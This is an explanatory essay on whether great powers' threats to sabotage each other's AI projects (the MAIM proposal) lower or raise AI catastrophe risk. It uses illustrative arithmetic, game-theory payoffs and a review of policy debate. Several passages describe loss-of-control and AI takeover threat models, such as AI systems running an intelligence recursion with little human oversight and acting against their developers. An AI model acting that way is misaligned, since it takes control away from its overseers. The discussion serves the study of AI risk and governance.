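# Do threats to sabotage rival AI projects lower or raise the risk of an AI catastrophe?

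## What it means to threaten a rival's AI project with sabotage

A sabotage threat is a state's threat to disrupt a rival's AI project if the project crosses some limit. The state may announce the threat or leave the rival to infer it, and the disruption could range from covert software tampering to a missile strike on a data centre. Since March 2025 the debate has centred on a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers, chiefly the United States and China, use such threats to deter each other from racing to build the most powerful AI. Supporters expect the threats to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe because a state that fears sabotage will slow down or stop. Critics say the same fear may lead it to hurry, hide its work and skimp on safety. Both effects could occur at once, and whether the threats raise or lower the risk would then depend on which effect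 is larger.

### Why a rival's success and a rival's accident both look dangerous

The proposal comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built yet. They are most concerned about reaching it through an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research where many AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

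Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways this could happen, including a slow one in which society hands over so many decisions to machines that it cannot take them back. The recursion matters most for sabotage threats, because it happens in data centres that a rival can threaten. It is also hard to make safe, because safeguards on existing systems work only some of the time and developers cannot test the later stages at full scale without risking loss of control. They argue that a recursion run at full speed would probably lead to loss of control, but nobody has measured how likely that is.

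The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes two outcomes that a state could face if a rival builds superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it might use it to find every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or to build a missile shield that works, and the state's nuclear deterrent would then count for little. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. Because both outcomes threaten the state, it has reason to want the project stopped even if it doesn't know which one is coming.

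The builder fears only one of the two outcomes, losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would, once out of control, also threaten the state that made it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this danger will make builders careful enough, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way could accept a risk of losing control well above ten per cent if the alternative is to fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project set the tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere at about three in a million.

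Not everyone agrees that a rival's success would be so decisive. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that it would have to bring a very sudden jump in military power, because other states could keep pace with a gradual one. Jacob Stokes is more doubtful in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Stokes uses the term, is AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. A state that had AGI would still need to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a bearable cost, and sometimes that might prove unworkable. If Stokes is right, states have less reason to fear a rival's success. They would still have reason to fear a rival's accident, and Stokes lists large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could upset the balance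 between Washington and Beijing.

### Denial and punishment

A state that wants to stop a rival's project without a war can try to deter it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, explains that deterrence makes an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. The deterring state names a red line, a limit that triggers a response if the rival crosses it, and must be able to see when that happens. The rival must believe that the deterring state can carry out its threat and that it will, even though doing so would hurt both states. The penalty must also outweigh what the rival hopes to gain.

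A state can deter a rival in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the rival's action likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to leave the rival worse off even if the action succeeds. American policy towards Taiwan uses both. Weapons for the island make a Chinese invasion more likely to fail, which is denial. The prospect of severe economic sanctions is punishment, because China might take Taiwan and still end up worse off than before.

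A threat to ruin a rival's training run or disable the data centre that hosts it is a threat of denial, while a threat to retaliate against the rival's power grid, trade or armed forces is a threat of punishment. MAIM relies mainly on denial, although its most extreme step, broader hostilities, crosses into punishment. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable because it is less likely to set off a spiral of retaliation. But denial has to make failure nearly certain, particularly when success could bring lasting military dominance, because a project that sabotage would only delay may still look worth pursuing.

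The type of threat also affects how the target state responds. A state threatened with denial can hide its project, make it harder to break, or finish it before an attack. Burying a data centre would not protect the state from sanctions. So although denial is less likely to start a war, it gives the target more reason to conceal its project and rush to finish it.

### From a call for airstrikes to MAIM

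States thought about crippling each other's weapons programmes long before anyone proposed doing the same to AI projects. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, applied this idea to AI in a March 2023 article for TIME. He expected that anyone who built an AI much smarter than humans under present conditions would accidentally kill everyone on Earth. He therefore called for governments to track every advanced chip sold and to halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Many readers took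 this as a proposal for nuclear strikes. In notes added two days later, Yudkowsky rejected that reading, cited Osirak as a precedent, and argued that states must spell out well in advance what they would use force over, because vagueness about this had helped start both world wars.

Yudkowsky's airstrike enforces a ban that the enforcers also obey. In a paper dated December 2024, Katzke and Futerman considered a world without a ban. They were responding to a growing faction in Washington that wanted a crash programme to build superintelligence. A commission advising Congress had just recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project. People who favour such a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accepted both assumptions and used them to argue against the race.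 If they are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. A cyberattack or a conventional strike might tempt them more than a nuclear one, because they could hope to keep the fighting limited.

A state could still race without much risk of attack if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret (which the authors think is nearly impossible at the necessary scale), or if its rivals believed they could win the race themselves. Outside those cases, the authors describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that nobody raced and will race only if it believes the others will. They propose an agreement that includes ways for each state to verify what the others are doing.

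Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in March 2025. Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for AI dominance, because each expects its rivals to disable any project that does. Katzke and Futerman had offered such an attack as a reason for a treaty, but under MAIM the threat of it keeps the peace, at least until states agree on something better. Each power both threatens its rivals and is threatened by them. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that MAIM is already the default. They think sabotage is easy enough that the powers need only recognise their position.

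### How one threat can slow a project and make it more dangerous

A sabotage threat can have two effects. The slowing effect is the fall in the chance that the target state builds dangerous AI within a given period, whether because of the threat alone or an actual attack. The rushing effect is the rise in the chance that the AI the target does build causes a catastrophe, because the target hurried, hid its work or cut back on safety.

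Suppose a state's AI project is two years away from an intelligence recursion, and its engineers have reserved the last nine months for testing whether they can control the result. A rival threatens to sabotage the project if the recursion begins. If the leaders gave up, the threat would only have slowed them. Suppose instead that they carry on and scatter the work over several secret sites, which delays it by a year. Afraid that the rival's spies will find the sites, they cut eight of the nine months of testing and turn away outside safety experts, any of whom might leak information. The recursion then starts four months later than planned, with a system that hardly anyone has tested.

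In that story, the same threat causes a four-month delay and adds danger. Four months might be enough for the two governments to reach an agreement or for researchers elsewhere to find a better method of control, but the time might also pass without either. If the leaders had hurried a little more, the threat would have added danger without causing any delay.

### AI development and official policy in late 2026

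American companies lead Chinese ones in frontier models by a matter of months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, attributes the gap to computing power. It says Chinese laboratories have world-class staff and have stayed close because of loopholes in American export controls and large-scale distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model to imitate a rival's. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its account of how they keep up deserves some caution.

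Anthropic describes a growing use of AI in training new models and expects this to accelerate progress. People still direct that work, so it falls short of an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from AI-assisted research. But the gap is shrinking, and any red line that states might draw at recursion is closer than it was when MAIM was proposed.

No government appears to have adopted a sabotage threat against rival AI projects as declared policy. Washington and Beijing have announced talks. In September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi Jinping's state visit reported a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety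 channel*, the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term. But the Chinese State Council's text, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews.com Staff's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers simply to AI. Two months later, after a further summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The incident channel could be useful if one side ever suspected the other of sabotage, but neither the dialogue nor the agreement on military decisions limits anybody's AI project.

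Harsher proposals come from outside government. Stokes recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If a surprise breakthrough brought China close, Stokes would have Washington consider military strikes, including preventive ones, on the data centres involved. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported the idea to American readers on 4 September. The next day, the Chinese outlet 看看新闻全球眼 published *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), in which Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, attributed such talk to American nervousness. Neither Stokes nor Peng speaks for a government. But a Chinese planner who reads the news now has reason to think Americans are discussing such strikes, and a threat that a state only infers can still affect its behaviour.

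The nearest thing to an official threat came from Iran during a war. On 3 April 2026, a Revolutionary Guards general published a video threatening OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi (Small Wars Journal, *Iran's Stargate Threat*, 2026). Iranian drones had already hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March, disrupting banking and payments across the Gulf for more than a day. The general threatened to act if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, so this was deterrence by punishment, but for something unrelated to AI. The episode is good evidence that a state will attack commercial data centres in wartime, but little evidence of whether a state would do so in peacetime to stop a training run by a rival with nuclear weapons.

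If superintelligence threatens every rival's survival, the absence of open threats is odd. MIRI was already asking in April 2025 why there had been no threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Two of Katzke and Futerman's exceptions would explain this. One side may not yet see superintelligence as a threat to its survival. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is far from the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Or both sides may still think they can win, since only months separate them. It is also possible that a government has prepared or begun sabotage and, with good reason, kept it secret.

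## How the two effects add up

The slowing effect and the rushing effect multiply each other, so some simple arithmetic can show how much of one it takes to cancel the other. Let *q* be the chance that the target state builds dangerous AI within some period, say ten years. Let *r* be the chance that this AI, once built, causes a catastrophe. Without a threat, the risk from the target's project is *q* × *r*. A sabotage threat cuts *q* by a fraction *d* (the slowing effect) and raises *r* by a fraction *a* (the rushing effect). The risk then becomes

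*q*(1 − *d*) × *r*(1 + *a*).

This is lower than before only if *a* is smaller than *d*/(1 − *d*).

Suppose the target has a 50% chance of building dangerous AI, and such AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 10%. Suppose a threat cuts the chance of building the AI by 30%, from 50% to 35%. If the resulting haste and secrecy make the AI 30% more likely to cause a catastrophe, raising that chance from 20% to 26%, the overall risk falls to 9.1%. If they make it 50% more likely, raising the chance to 30%, the overall risk rises to 10.5%. The two effects cancel out when the increase is about 43%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the four quantities.

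A strong threat can raise the danger much more than a weak one before it does net harm. If a threat makes dangerous AI 10% less likely to be built, it does net harm when the AI that still gets built is over 11% more dangerous. If it halves the likelihood, the danger would have to more than double. The worst kind of threat is therefore one that alarms the target without doing much to stop it.

The break-even condition does not include the starting values of *q* and *r*, but the starting value of *r* still matters because *r* cannot exceed 100%. If *r* starts at 20%, rushing can multiply it by five at most. If it starts at 75%, rushing can raise it by at most a third, so any threat that cuts *q* by more than 25% lowers the risk however recklessly the target behaves. Published figures vary about as widely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, draw on surveys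 of AI researchers to assign a 15% chance of catastrophe to a state that races. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of two rival countries, uses 75% for a single project at full speed, based on the judgement of forecasters at the AI Futures Project. For someone like Yudkowsky, who expects catastrophe almost regardless of who builds superintelligence, rushing can hardly raise the risk, so a threat's effect depends almost entirely on how much it slows the target.

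### When the threatening state also builds AI

So far the target has been the only state that could build dangerous AI. But a state that worries about a rival's project may well have its own. Suppose the threatening state builds the AI whenever the target does not, and that its version has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. With *d* and *a* both at 30%, the risks are as follows.

| | From the target's project | From the threatening state's project | From added war | Total |
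|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 10% | 7.5% | 0 | 17.5% |
| One-sided threat | 9.1% | 9.8% | 0 | 18.9% |
| Mutual threats | 9.1% | 6.8% | 0 | 15.9% |
| Mutual threats and a 2-point war risk | 9.1% | 6.8% | 2% | 17.9% |

The one-sided threat still lowers the risk from the target's project. But because the threat delays the target, the threatening state now builds the AI first 65% of the time instead of 50%, and this adds more risk than the threat removed.

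A one-sided threat can still help if the threatening state is much the safer builder. If *s* is the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, the break-even condition becomes

*a* < (1 − *s*/*r*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

With *s* at 15% and *r* at 20%, the target's AI can become only 11% more dangerous before the threat does harm, compared with 43% when the target was the only builder. If *s* were 5%, the limit would be 32%. If the two states are equally careful, any rushing makes the threat harmful. Each government may believe that its own project is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

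Gan models in more detail what happens when only one country slows down. In the model, a follower trails a leader by six months and gets most of its early progress by picking up the leader's methods. The monthly chance of a catastrophe depends on how capable each country's AI is, how fast it is improving and how much safety research has been done. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. It rises to 97% under a rule that only the leader must cap its monthly risk, and to 87% under a rule that only the leader must do research with older AI models. Both rules slow the leader late, when its AI is most dangerous, so the follower can catch up and have equally dangerous AI.

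Yet slowing only one country can also lower the risk. In the same model, the leader can pause for a year at the start, put its research computing into safety work and still stay ahead. This lowers the risk to 29%, almost as far as a year-long pause by both countries (27%). This result assumes that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. If the follower carries on regardless, the risk with a one-sided pause is 94%. The leader in Gan's model also slows down by choice. A state whose data centres are under attack is less likely to spend the lost months on safety research, so 29% probably understates the risk after sabotage.

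In the model, slowing the follower lowers the risk mainly if the leader uses the extra lead to pause for longer. If the leader already plans to pause for a year, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lowers the risk only from 29% to 28%. If the leader also lengthens the pause, the risk falls to 24%.

### Mutual threats and the risk of war

Under MAIM, each side threatens the other, so each side's chance of building the AI falls from 50% to 35%, and in the remaining 30% of cases nobody builds it. Those cases account for the whole fall in risk, from 17.5% to 15.9%. Because the threats affect both sides equally, the break-even point for *a* returns to 43%.

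*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world like this, in which the threat of sabotage might keep AI progress slow without many actual attacks. This would last only while states could see and disrupt each other's projects. They probably can while the most advanced training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, but that could change. If one state learned to hide its project, only its rival would slow down, and the combined effect would again be closer to the one-sided case.

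In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM delays American AI by at least six months. Delaney thinks the two sides might slow down together, because a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for American restraint. If China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, Delaney expects the United States would escalate. On this view, a one-sided slowdown is less useful than a mutual one and more likely to end in war.

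The added risk of war can easily cancel the gain from threats. If mutual threats add a 2-point risk of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe, the total risk is 17.9%, slightly above the 17.5% without threats. The break-even point is an added war risk of 1.6 points. For someone who considers a nuclear war only half as bad as losing control of AI, the 2 points count as 1, and the threats still do more good than harm.

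The sum should include only the war risk that the threats themselves add. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM published in AI Frontiers, argues that building superintelligence would create severe tension between states with or without MAIM. If that is right, the threats could even lower the risk of war, because a threat that stopped a project early might prevent a later war over it.

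It is unclear how likely such a war would be without threats. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, particularly while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at a runaway pace. They conclude that the effect of such AI on relations between states is very hard to predict. The war term could therefore be well above or below 2 points.

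### The projects that keep going

A threat may also change which projects survive. Suppose the target's leaders are equally likely to be cautious or reckless. If the AI is built, the chance of catastrophe is 10% under cautious leaders and 30% under reckless ones, so the average is still 20%. The threat persuades many cautious leaders to stop, which lowers their chance of building the AI from 50% to 20%. Reckless leaders ignore the threat and stay at 50%. The overall chance that the AI is built falls to 35%, as in the first example.

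If the threat had deterred both kinds of leader equally and nobody had rushed, the risk would have fallen from 10% to 7%. Instead it falls only to 8.5%, because most of the projects that continue are reckless ones. If rushing then makes every remaining project 30% more dangerous, the risk rises to just over 11%. With equal deterrence, the same amount of rushing would have given a risk of 9.1%, so uneven deterrence can be enough to make a threat raise the risk rather than lower it.

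Threats could plausibly work this way, because leaders who already fear losing control of their AI give up less by stopping. Anthropic makes a similar argument about companies in its safety policy, writing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, which supports its decision to keep building AI. But Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern between states in their model, where a cautious state in the lead may pause while a less cautious rival keeps going in the hope of overtaking it.

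Actual sabotage could weaken the effect, because an attack can disable a reckless project as well as a cautious one, while a threat works only on leaders who take notice of it. The effect of an attack depends instead on which projects the attacker can find and reach.

### Cutting corners to win back time

The arithmetic treats *d* and *a* as separate numbers, but one decision by the target can change both. Testing and gradual release make AI safer but take time, so a target that drops them builds AI that is more dangerous, and builds it faster. Suppose a threat would have cut the chance of dangerous AI by 30%, but the target saves enough time by skipping safety work to halve that reduction. Then *d* is only 15%, and the break-even point for *a* falls from 43% to 18%. If the skipped work makes the AI 30% more dangerous, the risk rises from 10% to about 11%.

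Other responses, such as scattering the work over secret sites, both slow the project and make it more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper that shares two authors with *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argues that the risk of AI taking over rises when development is very fast and less cautious. If so, the most harmful response to a threat would be to recover the lost speed by giving up caution, because that would make *a* larger and *d* smaller.

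### What the extra time is worth

The sums count only catastrophes within a fixed period, so a threat can appear to prevent a catastrophe that it only delays. Suppose the period is ten years, and a threat delays a project from year nine to year eleven. If the state then builds the same AI with the same faults, the catastrophe happens two years later and isn't counted. The delay prevents the catastrophe only if something improves in the meantime.

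Even a small improvement in AI safety could change whether the threat raises or lowers the risk. In the example where rushing made the AI 50% more dangerous, the risk rose from 10% to 10.5%. Safety research during the delay would cancel that increase if it made the AI 5% less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. In the one-sided case, both states' AI would have to become about 7% less dangerous for the threat to leave the risk unchanged.

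*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a powerful AI, which builds up month by month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on how far its abilities advance. Slower progress adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so it lowers the total risk only if people learn enough about safety in the extra months. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. In the two-country model, a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk to 29% when the freed computing power goes to safety research, but only to 71% when all of it goes to serving customers.

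Competition can also cancel part of the benefit of safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that race for a commercial prize. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their old speed. But they speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66%. States might do the same, especially if a threat gave them another reason to hurry.

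Extra time could still reduce the risk a lot. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75% if hardly anyone tries to reduce it. These are one researcher's judgements, and the lower figure assumes cooperation that sabotage threats might make harder to achieve. But if the estimates are roughly right, how states use a delay could matter more than whether a threat cuts *q* by 20% or 40%.

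Whether sabotage threats lower the risk therefore depends on three factual questions. How long do the threats delay rival projects, and does AI become safer in that time? How much do threatened projects cut back on safety? Can states tell when to strike, or would their mistakes lead to a war whose harm outweighs the benefit of the delay?

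## The case that sabotage threats lower the risk

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the rival kept control of it. They say large AI projects are also easy to find and disrupt, so a frightened state will disrupt them. Every great power can foresee this, so each holds back from a project that its rivals would wreck. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat alone could be enough, without any actual attack. They expect the stalemate to postpone superintelligence and prevent many of the situations in which people might lose control of AI. In the arithmetic above, they expect *q* to fall and see no reason for *r* to rise.

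The claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt depends on how companies build advanced AI today. In their defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argue that the best systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. They add that security at most companies would not keep out a capable intelligence service, and that a great power could block the fragile supply chain for the best AI chips for months or years. Projects would also be hard to hide. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks pointed out that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

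Some readers doubted that sabotage would do enough damage. Hendrycks announced the paper in a post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, where one commenter wrote that cyberattacks disable things for days or weeks at most, and that the industry has dozens of large data-centre campuses.

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Strategists have long worried about whether a state would carry out nuclear retaliation, since it would gain little once the damage was done. Sabotage may prevent the damage, so a state that feared a rival's superintelligence would have its own reasons to attack the project, even if it had never made a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the attacker can stay anonymous, because a project's leaders can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.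 In these respects a sabotage threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one, provided that the threatening state fears the project more than it fears the target's response.

The target's leaders must also expect the attack. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the people in charge on both sides already believe in it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that Chinese analysts have presumably understood the stakes as well as American analysts have. That is a good reason to think the capability will exist, but deterrence also requires the target's political leaders to know about it, which secret preparations don't ensure.

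Delaney restates the proposal as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing. It is also a recommendation, and another commenter on Hendrycks's post complained that the paper kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable. In the interview, Hendrycks was more careful. He described where the world might be later and doubted that China had yet considered anything like it. Whether sabotage would happen without MAIM affects how to judge the proposal. If states would sabotage each other anyway, MAIM only has to make the sabotage more orderly. If they wouldn't, it introduces unnecessary threats and any haste those threats cause.

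### Race pressure as the cause of haste

Supporters of MAIM agree that haste makes AI more dangerous, but they blame the race for that haste. They warn that officials who fear falling behind might accept a 10% risk of losing control, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would strike another's data centres, but they quote the MAIM paper's warning about officials with approval. They add that AI is quicker and easier to develop without regard for safety, so the developers who care least about safety may finish first.

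*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, offers a reason why fear of a disaster might not slow a race. Take a nuclear standoff first. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, it brings a disaster that costs *D*, and the strike itself costs *I*. A leader breaks even when

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

The worse the disaster, the larger the prize must be before anyone strikes. But in the paper's model of a race to AGI, the severity of the disaster, *D*, drops out of the formula. A state that waits will suffer the disaster anyway if its rival goes ahead, so greater fear of it gives leaders no more reason to wait.

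Sabotage could give leaders who fear an AI disaster a reason to hold back. Without sabotage, if one of two states held back, the other would still finish its project. But suppose each state can disable the other's project half the time. If both race, at least one project survives in 75% of cases. If one state holds back but still tries to sabotage the other, a project survives in only 50% of cases, so holding back makes the disaster less likely.

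The threat also makes trying to win less attractive, because a state can't profit from a project that its rival has destroyed. But this reduces haste only if a hurried project is about as easy to stop as a careful one. If sabotage stops 90% of projects, hurried or careful, skipping safety tests does little to protect a builder. If instead a careful project has a 10% chance of finishing undisturbed and a hurried one has a 40% chance, hurrying makes success four times as likely.

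Hendrycks expects states to shift their rivalry to other areas. He told Frazier and colleagues that they could compete in robotics, drones and AI chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after both had nuclear weapons and neither was seeking a monopoly on them. A leader who gave up on superintelligence would then be giving up less. Competition in chips could be a problem, though, because a state that made more and better chips during the stalemate could later run an intelligence recursion faster, leaving its rivals less time to react.

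In the same interview, Hendrycks said that competition largely dictates how AI companies behave, that they devote nearly all their effort to raising money for more computing power, and that their current safety research makes little difference. If he is right, skipping that research adds little risk, and the rushing effect is small. He also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 50%. If all of that came from dangerous AI that somebody builds, *r* would be at least 50%, and rushing could at most double it. But a government project that had set aside months to test its control over a recursion might lose much more safety work by rushing than today's companies would.

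Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum value safety research more highly, but they still count carefully designed deterrence among the possible alternatives to racing. They argue that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or use it for safety work, before it is replaced. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because much of it consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and a developer that doesn't dare to pause can do little about a bad result. A threat that slowed every racer would give researchers more time and make it easier for developers to act on the results.

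The two authors illustrate their case with payoffs for a state and its rival. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| What happens | Payoff to the state if racing makes sense | Payoff to the state according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, a state does better by racing whether or not its rival races, but with the second it does better by racing only if its rival races too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because a race increases the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff when neither races because both deterrence and cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI.

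They leave the bottom row at zero, but sabotage should change that payoff too, because a state that held back could disable a racing rival's project. If sabotage raised the payoff above 1, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and neither state would need to trust the other. Supporters of MAIM hope for roughly this outcome. If sabotage were weak or led to war, the payoff might stay below 1, and a state that expected its rival to race would still want to race.

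### The ladder and its upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. It starts with spying on the rival's project. The next steps are covert sabotage that spoils training runs, then open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. They place physical strikes on data centres above these, but think states probably won't need them. The top step is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

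They also want states to make the steps clear to each other in advance. This should mainly reduce the risk of war. A target that knows the steps is less likely to mistake the loss of a data centre for the start of a general attack, and it has several chances to stop before anyone fires a missile. Clear steps may also strengthen the slowing effect, because leaders will find a threat of limited sabotage easier to believe than a threat to start a war. But a target that knows the first steps are mild may decide to put up with them.

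Building data centres far from cities should reduce the risk of war too. In the interview, Hendrycks compared this to the superpowers' shift from aiming nuclear weapons at each other's cities to aiming them at military bases. If the power plant that serves a data centre also serves a city, an attack on it will hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI, and their government will be under pressure to hit back. Sabotage of a remote site does less harm and is therefore easier to threaten, though it may also be more tempting to carry out.

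Hendrycks recommends that the United States get better at spying on foreign AI projects and at disabling data centres by cyberattack. Both should slow AI projects further. They should also make war less likely, because a state that can stop a project quietly has less need to use missiles.

The request not to harden data centres against other great powers does the most to counter rushing. Hiding a project, scattering it over several sites and shutting out outside experts all protect it, but they also make it harder to run safely. A state that agreed to leave its project exposed would have less reason to do any of them. Hendrycks argues for this largely on practical grounds. To keep out a superpower, American companies would have to dismiss their Chinese researchers, demand security clearances from everyone else and perhaps move the remaining staff to the desert. This would take years, and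 they would lose much of their lead. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, he recommends security that can stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, and thinks stopping a great power matters much less.

This is still hard to achieve, because a rival that can sabotage a project can usually steal from it too. Theft might make the race less intense, since a state that can copy the leader's model need not fear falling far behind. But it would also give the thief a powerful system without the staff who had studied its faults.

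Inspections should reduce both rushing and the risk of war. A state that lets inspectors in has less to gain from secrecy, and a rival that can see what a data centre is doing is less likely to attack the wrong one. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory to watch for military preparations. But a state can't arrange inspections or an agreed escalation ladder alone. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes MAIM as emerging naturally but needing upkeep by the United States and China, both separately and together. Most measures that would calm the target need its cooperation, while those a state can take alone, such as better spying and better cyberattacks, mostly strengthen the threat.

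### Steering a rival away from recursion

Critics at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and at MIRI have objected that a determined rival might carry on despite the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if states tie the threat to an especially dangerous method, above all an intelligence recursion, even a determined rival will find that method less attractive and may choose a safer one.

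If this worked, a threat could lower the risk without causing any delay. Suppose the target has a 50% chance of building dangerous AI. In 60% of the cases where it does, it uses a recursion, which has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. In the other 40%, people stay in charge of the research and the chance is only 5%. The average chance of catastrophe across these cases is 20%, so the overall risk is 10%, as in the earlier examples. If a threat persuades the target to keep people in charge in half of the recursion cases, the average falls to 12.5% and the overall risk to about 6%. Even if the target went into hiding and rushed in the remaining recursion cases, raising the chance of catastrophe in them from 30% to 50%, the overall risk would be just over 9%, still below the original 10%.

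For this to happen, the threatening state must be able to tell the two methods apart. That may be hard, because both could use the same chips in the same building to run AI models that do research. They differ in how many of the decisions people still make, which satellite images can't show. The threatening state would need spies inside the project or permission to inspect it. It would also need to find out in time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, while MIRI thinks it could take only days or weeks.

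The target must also believe that choosing the safer method will spare it from attack, and here the steering claim conflicts with the rest of the case for MAIM. A project that keeps people in charge might still produce superintelligence, only later and under better control, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to fear a rival that controls superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use it peacefully. A rival that followed their reasoning would therefore have grounds to sabotage the careful project too.

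The same threat could push the target towards either method, depending on whether its leaders think restraint will protect them. If they expect an attack whichever method they use, they may prefer a recursion because it is faster, and a slow project gives the rival more time to strike. Suppose the threat raises the share of projects that use a recursion from 60% to 80%. The average chance of catastrophe then rises from 20% to 25%, and the overall risk from 10% to 12.5%.

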